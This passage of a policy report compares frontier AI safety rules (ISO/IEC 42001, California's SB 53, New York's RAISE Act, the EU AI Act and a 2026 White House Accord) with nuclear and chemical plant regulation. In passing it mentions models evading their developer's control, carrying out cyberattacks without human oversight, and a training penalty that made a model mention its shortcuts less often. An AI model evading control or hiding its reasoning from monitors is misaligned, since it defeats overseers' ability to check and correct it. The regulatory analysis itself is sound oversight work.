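Quantitative risk modelling is further along in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues cite nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which use representative scenarios, estimates of the risk without AI, and test results as evidence of what an AI model adds. Ordinary cyberattacks are common, so researchers can compare the estimates with past attacks, but there is no comparable history for loss of control over an AI model. Experts can still offer judgements, but researchers have barely explored how well these work for frontier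 AI. Campos and colleagues concede that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks, which their proposal requires, is still difficult.

Because the evidence is weak, it matters which estimate a company uses. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for assessing the "realistic likelihood" of a risk, where applicable. That wording seems to favour a middle estimate over a pessimistic one, although a company could choose to be cautious. At 1 in 10,000, a company using the minimal system's $5 million rule would easily accept the risk. At 1 in 80, its own expected loss would be $12.5 million, so it would reject the risk even though the rule ignores everyone else's losses.

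## How do nuclear and chemical plants combine general and hazard-specific rules?

Operators of reactors and refineries also face disasters too rare for any one site to estimate their probability from its own experience. Both industries have for decades used management systems with policies, audits and corrective action much like those in ISO/IEC 42001. Governments add hazard-specific rules, each written for one kind of danger, such as a design criterion for reactors or a required analysis before a plant handles chlorine.

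### Reactors: quality assurance and a licence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards on which many governments base their own rules. One of them, GSR Part 2 (2016), covers leadership and management for safety. It makes senior managers responsible for safety and requires an integrated management system, so that they consider safety together with costs and schedules. This year the agency added a guide to meeting these requirements. Certifico's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026) describes the guide as intended for operators, regulators and other organizations that contribute to safety.

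To run a reactor, an operator needs more than good management. A companion standard, GSR Part 4, requires every facility to have a safety assessment, in proportion to its danger, before it starts operating, according to Poghosyan's (2025) training course slides, *IAEA General Safety Requirements GSR Part 4 (Rev.1)*. Under the IAEA's basic principles, the operator must satisfy the regulator that its safety measures are adequate.

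American rules divide the work in a similar way. NRC's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains 18 quality assurance criteria. It dates from June 1970, and the NRC last amended it in March 2026. An ISO 9001 auditor would recognize most of its topics, such as document control, purchasing, corrective action and audits. But some of its requirements are firmer than anything in ISO/IEC 42001:

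- The people who check quality need enough authority to raise problems, and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.
- Somebody other than the original designer has to verify a design. If the company verifies a feature only by testing, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.
- Nobody may inspect their own work.
- A company may set mandatory "hold points", beyond which work cannot proceed until its designated representative consents.

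A hold point is much like the imaginary developer's halting rule. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the managers who accept the remaining risk to be independent in this way.

Yet Appendix B contains no limit on temperature, pressure or radiation. It defines quality control as controlling an item "to predetermined requirements", which come from other rules and from the licence. NRC's *Appendix A to Part 50* sets general design criteria on subjects such as fire, natural disasters and the successive barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted these criteria, it already required construction permit applicants to submit their main design criteria and explain how the design related to them, according to its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*.

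Suppose a licensed design requires a coolant pipe to withstand a certain pressure. Under Appendix B, the company has to copy that figure correctly into the drawings, use a qualified welder and have a different person inspect the weld. If the figure is too low, the company can do all of this perfectly and still install a pipe that bursts. The safety analysis and the regulator's review of it are meant to catch that mistake.

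### ISO 9001 in the nuclear supply chain

NRC's *Approaches for Adopting More Widely Accepted International Quality Standards* (2003) compared ISO 9001 with Appendix B to examine whether a general standard could replace it. According to a summary by Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy, NRC staff found ISO 9001 less specific on design, software, faulty items, audits and training. The staff expected companies to add their own requirements. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, made a similar comparison that year and found one definite gap, independent inspection, as well as subjects on which Appendix B was more explicit.

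ISO 19443 fills some of these gaps. It adapts ISO 9001 for organizations that supply products and services important to nuclear safety, as Jensen Hughes' *Lessons Learned from Implementing ISO 9001/19443* (2024) explains. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, reports that few suppliers use it and that it may still fall short of Appendix B.

NEI's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025) therefore starts from plain ISO 9001. Reactor closures and the cost of maintaining a special nuclear quality programme have driven suppliers out of the market, just as developers plan new reactors. Under the NEI's method, a purchaser that wants a valve from an ISO 9001-certified factory goes through these steps:

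1. It identifies which parts of Appendix B apply to the valve.
2. It compares the factory's quality system with them.
3. It adds whatever is missing, either to the purchase contract or to its own checks.
4. It accepts the valve under its own quality programme, which must already comply with Appendix B.

The valve must also meet the nuclear design requirements, including proof that it would work during an earthquake. The certificate saves the purchaser some work, but it is not evidence of earthquake resistance. Even the NEI's proposal keeps the design requirements intact, although the NEI has an obvious interest in cheaper suppliers.

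### The American overhaul of 2026

On 1 July, the NRC (2026) announced its most comprehensive revision of reactor licensing in decades, partly to carry out a May 2025 executive order. The proposal includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants that meet certain conditions. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, Appendix T's criteria are consistent with ISO 9001 and the nuclear industry's own quality standard. The NRC could also stop overseeing some suppliers directly.

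This is partly a victory for general standards, but an applicant would still have to submit its quality management system to the NRC for approval. It would also have to address any gaps between its chosen industry standard and the new criteria, and get the NRC's approval again before changing the system. Requiring approval for changes would close the main loophole in the imaginary developer's extended system, which lets managers weaken safeguards without outside approval.

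The proposal also loosens some technical limits. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that many acceptance criteria are fixed figures for temperature, pressure or dose, based on what engineers knew when they wrote them. Applicants could propose alternatives based on risk analysis. This supports the argument that fixed limits go out of date, although the NRC would still review the alternatives.

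The NRC is moving in the opposite direction on radiation. On the same day, it proposed dropping the principle that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relying on explicit numerical limits instead. Officials complained that the principle had led to open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses. The NRC expects numerical limits to be less burdensome than this flexible principle, so fixed limits are not always stricter.

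The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wants the Commission to review a final version around the end of this year or early next year. Appendix T was still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported the first major change to reactor rules finalized under the executive order. That change was a different rule, which lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors.

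The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Detailed rules are expensive, and the shortage of nuclear suppliers shows that they can also drive away competent firms.

### Chemical plants: a rule triggered by weight

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, established the main American rule on chemical accidents in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the text of that date in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* on eCFR, a continuously updated online version of federal regulations.

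The rule covers any process involving a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, 1,500 for chlorine and 250 for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A company with 2,000 pounds of chlorine in one process cannot exclude that process from its safety programme by drawing a convenient boundary, the way the minimal system's research division excluded its training runs.

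The employer's main duties are as follows:

- **Process safety information.** It compiles data on the chemicals, the equipment and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure.
- **Process hazard analysis.** A team examines how the process could go wrong, using a recognized method. In a hazard and operability study, for example, it considers what would happen if a flow or pressure departed from the design. The team must include somebody with experience of that process, and must consider earlier incidents, human error, the failure of safeguards and the location of buildings. The employer repeats the analysis at least every five years.
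- **Management of change.** Before any change other than a replacement in kind, the employer considers its technical basis, its effect on safety and who must authorize it.
- **Pre-startup safety review.** Before hazardous chemicals enter a new facility, the employer confirms that the equipment matches the design, that staff have finished their training and that it has resolved or implemented the recommendations from the hazard analysis.
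- **Incident investigation.** Within 48 hours, the employer starts investigating any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so.
- **Audits.** At least every three years, the employer checks that its procedures are adequate and that people follow them.

Most of these are management duties, and they fit well into Coglianese and Lazer's category of management-based regulation. The employer works out its own safe limits, and the rule does not set an acceptable risk of death. The rule requires less frequent audits than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, and employers may conduct their own. It is hazard-specific because it determines which dangers a company must analyse, and when.

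The duty to manage change is particularly relevant to the imaginary developer's internal launch, where the company could argue that doubling the number of users was not a "significant" change. In a chemical plant, the duty applies unless the change is a replacement in kind. Reviewing only the "significant" changes to a model's code, instead of every change, would clearly alter a procedure. A company under a similar rule would therefore have to consider the effect on safety before reducing the review, though it could still approve the reduction.

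The chemical rule also requires an investigation after a near-disaster even if everybody followed the procedures, whereas Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 applies when an organization has failed to meet a requirement.

### Gaps in the chemical rule

The rule's precise boundary also leaves gaps. It exempts oil and gas drilling, for example, and many flammable liquids in unpressurized tanks. A company can also avoid the rule by keeping less of a chemical on site, which OSHA's guidance recommends to small businesses. This often improves safety, because less chlorine can do less damage, but cutting from 1,500 pounds to 1,499 hardly helps.

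Lists can miss dangers too. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reviewed 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between 1980 and 2001. More than half involved chemicals that federal process safety rules didn't cover. Many substances are safe enough in storage but dangerous when heated or mixed with the wrong substance. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could have the same weakness, since two modest abilities may be dangerous in combination.

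OSHA's definition of a catastrophic release covers only serious danger to employees in the workplace. The Environmental Protection Agency has a separate programme to protect the surrounding community. A rule can therefore leave out many potential victims even when everyone agrees on the hazard.

### Seveso III and IEC 61511

The European Union's main law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, which has applied since June 2015. It is named after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976. Like the American rule, it uses threshold quantities, but it sets two for each substance, such as 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine.

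Above the lower threshold, an operator must adopt a policy for preventing major accidents and carry it out through a management system. Above the higher threshold, it must also give the authorities a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and demonstrates that the operator has taken the necessary measures. Authorities normally inspect these larger sites at least once a year. They must prohibit a site from operating if the operator's measures are seriously deficient, even when its records are good.

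The lower European threshold for chlorine is nearly 15 times the American one. OSHA's rule protects workers, while the directive also protects the public and the environment. But the gap still shows how much judgement goes into setting a threshold, even for a gas that chemists have understood for more than a century. Regulators of frontier AI shouldn't expect to derive their thresholds from science alone.

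IEC 61511 covers one kind of safeguard, the safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, control logic and devices such as valves to shut down a process automatically when something goes wrong. The standard's second edition, from 2016, combines management duties, including competence, planning and audits, with numerical reliability targets.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years, and operators responding to an alarm prevent nine out of ten of these overflows. That leaves one overflow every 100 years. If the company will tolerate only one in 50,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. This falls within "safety integrity level 2", which covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The company then has to design, test and maintain the system to that level.

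IEC 61511 provides the method, but the company or its regulator sets the tolerable frequency. The American chemical rule connects general duties to such technical standards by requiring employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Frontier AI has few established practices that a law could refer to in the same way.

### The Texas City explosion

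On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. According to the CSB's 2007 report, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge could measure only the bottom part of the tower. When the tower was nearly full, the gauge showed less than ten feet of liquid and a falling level. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

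The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a drum with a stack that vented into the open air, not to a flare that would have burned it safely. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to the unit.

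The process safety rule had applied to the refinery since 1992 and addressed many of these failures. BP's procedures called for a pre-startup safety review, but staff did not do one. People moved into the trailers before BP had completed the safety actions from its management-of-change process. The stack had released flammable vapour before. OSHA had cited the refinery over a similar drum in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement.

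The CSB also criticized OSHA for carrying out very few of the thorough inspections needed to enforce the rule, and none at refineries in the decade before the explosion. OSHA later fined BP more than $21 million.

Managers had been relying on injury rates, which were the wrong measure of process safety. In 2004 the refinery had its lowest recorded injury rate, although three workers died there that year. At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety.

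Personal injuries and explosions mostly have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't prevent an explosion caused by a faulty level gauge. Minor injuries are also common enough that a company can track its progress monthly, while a refinery can go for years without an explosion despite serious faults.

A frontier developer could easily repeat this mistake. The minimal system measures service reliability and how fast staff answer complaints, and both could improve while the model became more dangerous. Even a measure that sounds relevant can mislead. For example, Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often.

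Texas City is also evidence against relying on hazard-specific rules alone. BP had a duty to analyse hazards and control changes, but it did not reliably follow its procedures, repair known faults or get bad news to senior managers. A management system is meant to ensure that a company does these things. A conscientious ISO-style audit might well have found the missing pre-startup review, though it would have been less useful for judging whether the stack was acceptable.

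### Did the hazard-specific rules reduce accidents?

The American rule's effect on disasters is hard to establish. It took effect nationwide while companies were automating their plants and the Environmental Protection Agency was introducing its own rules. Researchers could compare sites that store just above and just below a threshold amount, but companies can choose which side to be on by changing how much they store.

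Small numbers make it even harder to tell whether a rule worked. If an industry averages five disastrous explosions a decade, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about one decade in four. A fall from five to three after a new rule would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked.

Accident investigations are more informative about particular failures. Investigators can show that a company skipped a required review and that the review would probably have caught the problem, but they can't count the explosions that reviews prevented elsewhere. The case for these rules rests mainly on engineering reasoning and these investigations. That is still a better basis than a certificate offers, because an investigator can trace how a missing safeguard led to an accident.

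### How far does the comparison with frontier AI hold?

The four regimes leave different decisions to the company.

| Decision | US reactor | US chemical plant | Large EU chemical site | Frontier developer under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity covered? | Set by law | Depends on the weight of the chemical | Depends on the weight of the chemical | Developer decides |
| What are the design limits? | Regulator sets criteria and reviews the design | Employer decides, following accepted engineering practice | Operator decides and justifies them in a safety report | Developer decides |
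| May work start? | Regulator decides | Employer decides, after the required reviews | Operator decides, but authorities can prohibit it | Developer decides |
| Who checks later? | Government inspectors | Government inspectors, often rarely | Government inspectors, normally every year | Certifying body, if the developer wants a certificate |

By law, neither nuclear nor chemical companies can use their management systems to decide whether a listed hazard is covered. Reactor companies also can't decide for themselves whether their designs are safe enough. American chemical companies have more freedom to make that judgement, but they have to analyse the hazards before they start operating.

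Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from nuclear power and aviation, which combine event trees with fault trees to find possible routes to an accident. They want developers to map the path from a model's capabilities to real harm in the same way, and to do most of this work before training so that it causes less delay. They also found that companies' safety frameworks generally ignored the literature on risk management.

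They also point out that frontier developers, unlike plant operators, have few safeguards against the most serious dangers, so the main thing developers can adjust is how capable the model is. BP could have connected the stack to a flare, moved the trailers and still run the refinery. A frontier developer might have to forgo building the more capable model to stay within its risk tolerance, which makes compliance much more expensive.

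AI's hazards are also less stable. Chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1992, so a threshold set then is still useful. AI models gain new abilities within months, and training methods can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. A regulator could measure the computing power used in training about as objectively as a weight of chlorine, but computing power is a much less reliable indicator of danger. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the hazard more directly but are easier to get wrong.

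Coglianese and Crum's doubts about uniform performance tests for general-purpose AI are a good reason not to copy reactor design limits. Those doubts apply less strongly to a rule like the one for chemical plants, which lets employers set the numerical limits but specifies when they must do the analysis.

Enforcement also differs. The NRC assigns resident inspectors to reactor sites. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble these inspectors in some ways, but they are there at the companies' invitation and cannot order a model out of use.

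Nuclear plants had safety rules before the science of reactor risk was mature, which suggests that governments need not wait for the science of AI risk to become as mature as nuclear engineering. Appendix B appeared in 1970, five years before the first comprehensive American study of the probability of reactor accidents, and the NRC did not adopt numerical safety goals until the 1980s. OSHA's chemical rule gave companies until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses, in an order based partly on how dangerous the processes were.

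Early nuclear regulators dealt with uncertainty by requiring wide safety margins and permission before construction. Nieh now wants to remove what he calls "unnecessary conservatism", and the NRC can cite decades of operating experience to support him. Advocates of flexible AI rules are asking for similar freedom without comparable experience to cite.

Under a rule like the American one for chemicals, the imaginary developer's research division could not have left the training run out of its safety programme. It would have had to analyse the virus danger before the run began, and the curious researcher's score of 44 on day 50 could have triggered a formal investigation within 48 hours. The head of research could still have called the risk acceptable and continued. Under a rule like reactor licensing, the company would have needed a regulator's permission to begin the run.

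## How do frontier AI laws and codes refer to the standards?

A law can make use of a private standard without repeating its contents. The American chemical rule does this when it requires employers to document that their equipment follows accepted engineering practice. For a frontier developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, the value of such a reference depends on its legal effect, and there are at least five possibilities:

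- **Disclosure.** The developer must explain how it uses standards, even if the honest answer is that it uses none.
- **Permission to rely.** The developer may use a standard to meet a legal duty, as far as the standard covers that duty.
- **Presumption of conformity.** Authorities treat a developer that follows the standard as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise.
- **Defence.** A company accused of a breach can avoid liability by proving, among other things, that it followed the standard.
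- **Mandate.** The developer must follow the standard. American reactor rules, for example, incorporate parts of an engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels, so a plant that breaks those parts breaks the law.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. The EU's AI Act offers a presumption of conformity, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not qualify for it. None of these laws makes the standard mandatory.

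### California requires a description

California's SB 53 lists standards first among the ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover. The developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act does not name a standard, set a date for adopting one, or define industry consensus. A developer could seemingly satisfy the requirement by writing that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for training runs, because that describes an approach.

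The Act leaves developers much less choice about which models the framework covers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The framework must apply to the company's frontier models, whichever division trains them, so the imaginary developer could not exclude the research division's models by leaving them outside the boundary of its minimal system.

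The compute threshold makes it slightly unclear how the Act applies to unfinished models. Suppose the 100-day training run will use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace. The company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts the run, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. But the model passes the threshold only around day 67. On a literal reading, it is not yet a frontier model on day 50, when novices first score above 40 with its help. That would be a weak argument for ignoring the result, since the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a frontier model's development.

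### When a description becomes a promise

A large developer that breaches its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable against a developer that refers to it in its framework, depending on the wording of the reference.

The imaginary developer could choose among these:

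| What the framework contains | What the company then has to do | What could put it in breach |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that staff follow developments in international standards | Have somebody follow them | Almost nothing |
| A statement that customer access is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 | Make sure the statement is true and not misleading | Implying that the certificate also covers training |
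| A commitment to run all training within a system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 | Bring research into the system and follow every clause there | One training run outside the system |

A cautious lawyer would recommend vaguer commitments, because a developer that commits to more takes on more legal risk. A penalty for broken commitments can therefore discourage companies from making them. The Act limits this effect by requiring some content on each of the ten subjects, but it does not require the content to be ambitious.

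The second row depends on a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company complies with its framework. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It could matter for certificates, because an advertisement that left out the certificate's scope might mislead readers about what the auditors examined.

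A penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of the decisions it is meant to influence. If the extended system's tests on days 25, 50 and 75 were part of the published framework, and the company skipped all three, it might face $3 million in penalties. A three-week halt would cost it about $30 million. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the penalty for not carrying out the plan is too low to sway a company that considers only money, even if it is certain to be caught. Damage to the company's reputation could exceed the penalty.

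Under SB 53, the company can also change the promise, but it must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan changes to its management system but not to tell the public about them. Management could still dissolve the Safety Board under SB 53. If the framework included the Board, outsiders would find out, but possibly not until the training run had passed its next test date.

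Because SB 53 does not require audits, enforcement also depends on someone reporting breaches to the attorney general. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends similar channels, and California requires them without mentioning the standard. The curious researcher who tried the virus test on day 50 might not qualify for SB 53's protection, because assessing that risk was not part of the job, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

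### One place where federal guidance can replace state rules

SB 53 gives outside documents a stronger effect in its rules for reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it follows that document. If the developer then fails to meet the document's standards, it violates SB 53.

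In this way, a voluntary federal guide could become binding on a developer that opts in. NIST could conceivably write a suitable guide, which would have to cover incident reporting and aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could not qualify on its own because it isn't a federal document. Its incident-reporting controls also set no deadline like California's, which is normally 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

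Standards may also influence who has to comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It has to consider widely accepted national and international standards, including any thresholds they contain for managing catastrophic risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such thresholds.

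### What California counts as catastrophic

Earlier examples used "catastrophic risk" loosely, for very large harm to the public. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

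- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers a kind of danger that the standard does not name. Under it, a developer that covers only outages and customer complaints has not described its approach to catastrophic risk. The definition also resembles the one in Guide 51 in counting harm to people and property regardless of the developer's objectives. It determines which risks the developer has to discuss, but not how much risk the developer may accept, because it gives no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

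The imaginary disaster with $10 billion in losses would not qualify on cost alone if most of the losses were wages and cancelled business, because these are not damage to property. It would qualify if more than 50 people fell seriously ill. Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not qualify. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage apparently would not qualify either if a human hacker directed the model throughout. The first item covers only weapons, and the second requires the absence of meaningful oversight. Many developers' own frameworks still treat help to human hackers as a serious danger.

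In the virus example, it is unclear whether the model's help counts as "expert-level". Novices score 48 out of 100 with the model's help and 20 without it. The company could argue that 48 is not an expert's score, while a critic could answer that the model gave expert-level advice and the novices carried it out clumsily. The Act does not settle this, and neither would an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer arguing that a release adds little to what people can already get can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's downloadable model. In the earlier example, four companies each compared their own model with the last one released, and together they raised the best open model's score from 43 to 71. They could not use this exclusion to leave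 the danger out of their assessments, though the Act would not have stopped them from releasing the weights.

### New York removed its limit on releases

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required an annual independent audit. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

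ISO/IEC 42001 might have mattered more under the original law. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would have needed a benchmark for the company's conduct, and a developer would probably have offered its certificate as evidence of care. The attorney general could have replied that the certificate did not cover the decision to release the model. That dispute is less likely to arise under the RAISE Act now that the prohibition is gone.

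Cooley describes the framework requirements in New York's amended Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk, as copied from California's, so the item on standards should carry over, although Cooley's summary does not list it. The definition is slightly broader on casualties than the original Act's, which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Like California, New York lets companies use designated federal rules for incident reporting, but they must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

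New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, while the California agency has no comparable power. The New York office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and could perhaps require developers to name the standards they use and publish the scope of any certificate. Penalties in New York reach $3 million for repeat violations, but the amendments removed the special protections for employees who report dangers.

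A large developer also has to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement covers company names, addresses, certain owners and contacts, so a developer could complete it without having assessed the model.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

Under European product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard has long been presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority can still challenge it.

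Article 40 of the AI Act extends this arrangement to high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools, and to general-purpose models. A standard qualifies only if a European standards body adopts it at the European Commission's request and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption then applies only to the duties that the standard covers.

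Despite its European designation, ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the required reference is missing from the Official Journal. The designation makes the standard easy to mistake for a harmonised one.

The standard's content would also be a problem. The Commission has found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires for high-risk systems. Frontier developers face a different difficulty because their main duties come from Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models and covers technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's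 figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

ISO/IEC 42001 could help a company organize this work, but it does not specify how to test a general-purpose model or what security its weights need. An official who presumed compliance with Article 55 from a certificate would therefore be assuming that the company had met most of the article's requirements.

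European standards work has concentrated on high-risk systems. The Commission's 2023 request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers. A draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, went out for public comment in October 2025. It is meant to supply the quality management standard that ISO/IEC 42001 could not, but it was written to support Article 17, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. Following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55, which cover general-purpose models.

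### What the Code allows in the meantime

Both articles let providers rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models therefore serves in place of a standard that nobody has completed yet. The code's signatories recognize that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so its legal effect is weaker than a presumption of conformity.

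Recital (d) of the Code's safety and security chapter lets signatories rely on international standards "to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. Measure 7.3, on what a developer reports to the AI Office about its risks and safeguards, also mentions such standards in connection with security. A developer that relies on a standard under these passages still has to match it to the Code's provisions one by one.

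For the imaginary developer's extended system, the standard would help with only some of the Code's requirements. The Code requires companies to make people responsible for systemic risk and give them resources. Records under clauses 5.3 and 7.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 could provide much of the evidence for this, and internal audits would help show that the arrangements work. But the Code also calls for capability tiers, safety margins and tests at set points in a model's life. The standard covers none of these, so the company would have to rely on the thresholds and test schedule that it voluntarily added to the management system. An identical certificate for the minimal system would be worth far less, because that system has no such additions.

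A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard has to show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance. It could submit its ISO/IEC 42001 documents as part of its case. The Commission would then judge whether they met the legal duties, which the certification auditors did not have to assess.

### Colorado's defence

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave management frameworks more legal weight than any frontier AI law does. It mainly aimed to prevent discrimination caused by high-risk systems that help decide matters such as employment, loans and housing. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how a defence can work than as a guide to current Colorado law.

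Under that text, a company accused of a violation could defend itself by proving both that it had discovered and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognized framework at least as strict as the law. The statute also named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the documents for judging whether a company's own risk management was reasonable. Texas adopted a similar defence in 2025.

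A defence rewards a company for looking for its own mistakes, which partly answers Coglianese and Lazer's worry that firms will avoid searching for expensive problems. But basing a defence on a guidance document is awkward. It is unclear how many of NIST's suggestions a company would have to follow to be "in compliance", and Colorado referred to the latest version of the framework. NIST is now revising it, partly to remove references to diversity, so a federal agency could change the content of a state defence against discrimination claims without any vote in Colorado.

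The requirement to correct the violation would also work badly for some frontier decisions, because a developer cannot take back published weights the way a bank can reconsider loan applications that its system wrongly rejected. A frontier law that copied only the second half of Colorado's defence, compliance with a recognized framework, would protect a developer whose certified management system never covered the decision that caused the harm.

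### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page voluntary text with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each layer has a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 or related practice, although the details differ.

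| Layer of the Accord | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Risk treatment and operation (6.1.3 and 8) | The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and it covers training |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that staff fix problems | Internal audit and corrective action (9.2 and 10) | The team checks these controls in particular, not the management system as a whole |
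| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Certification, which is optional | The Accord does not define who is qualified or independent |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others | Management review (9.3) | The standard lets the managers in charge conduct the review |

The first and last rows address two of the standard's gaps. A developer following the Accord could not leave training outside its controls or let only its executives see bad findings. But the Accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

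Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each signatory agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

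The Accord commits each company to having its own "minimum internal standards" in place, rather than a common set. Neither Mascellino's summary of the Accord nor the published list of deadlines mentions ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or any other existing standard. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they agree on some, SB 53's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" could become more useful, and the voluntary Accord could gain some legal force. A large developer would have to describe in its California framework how it approached incorporating practices it had helped to write, and any commitment it made there would be enforceable.

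#### Who counts as an auditor?

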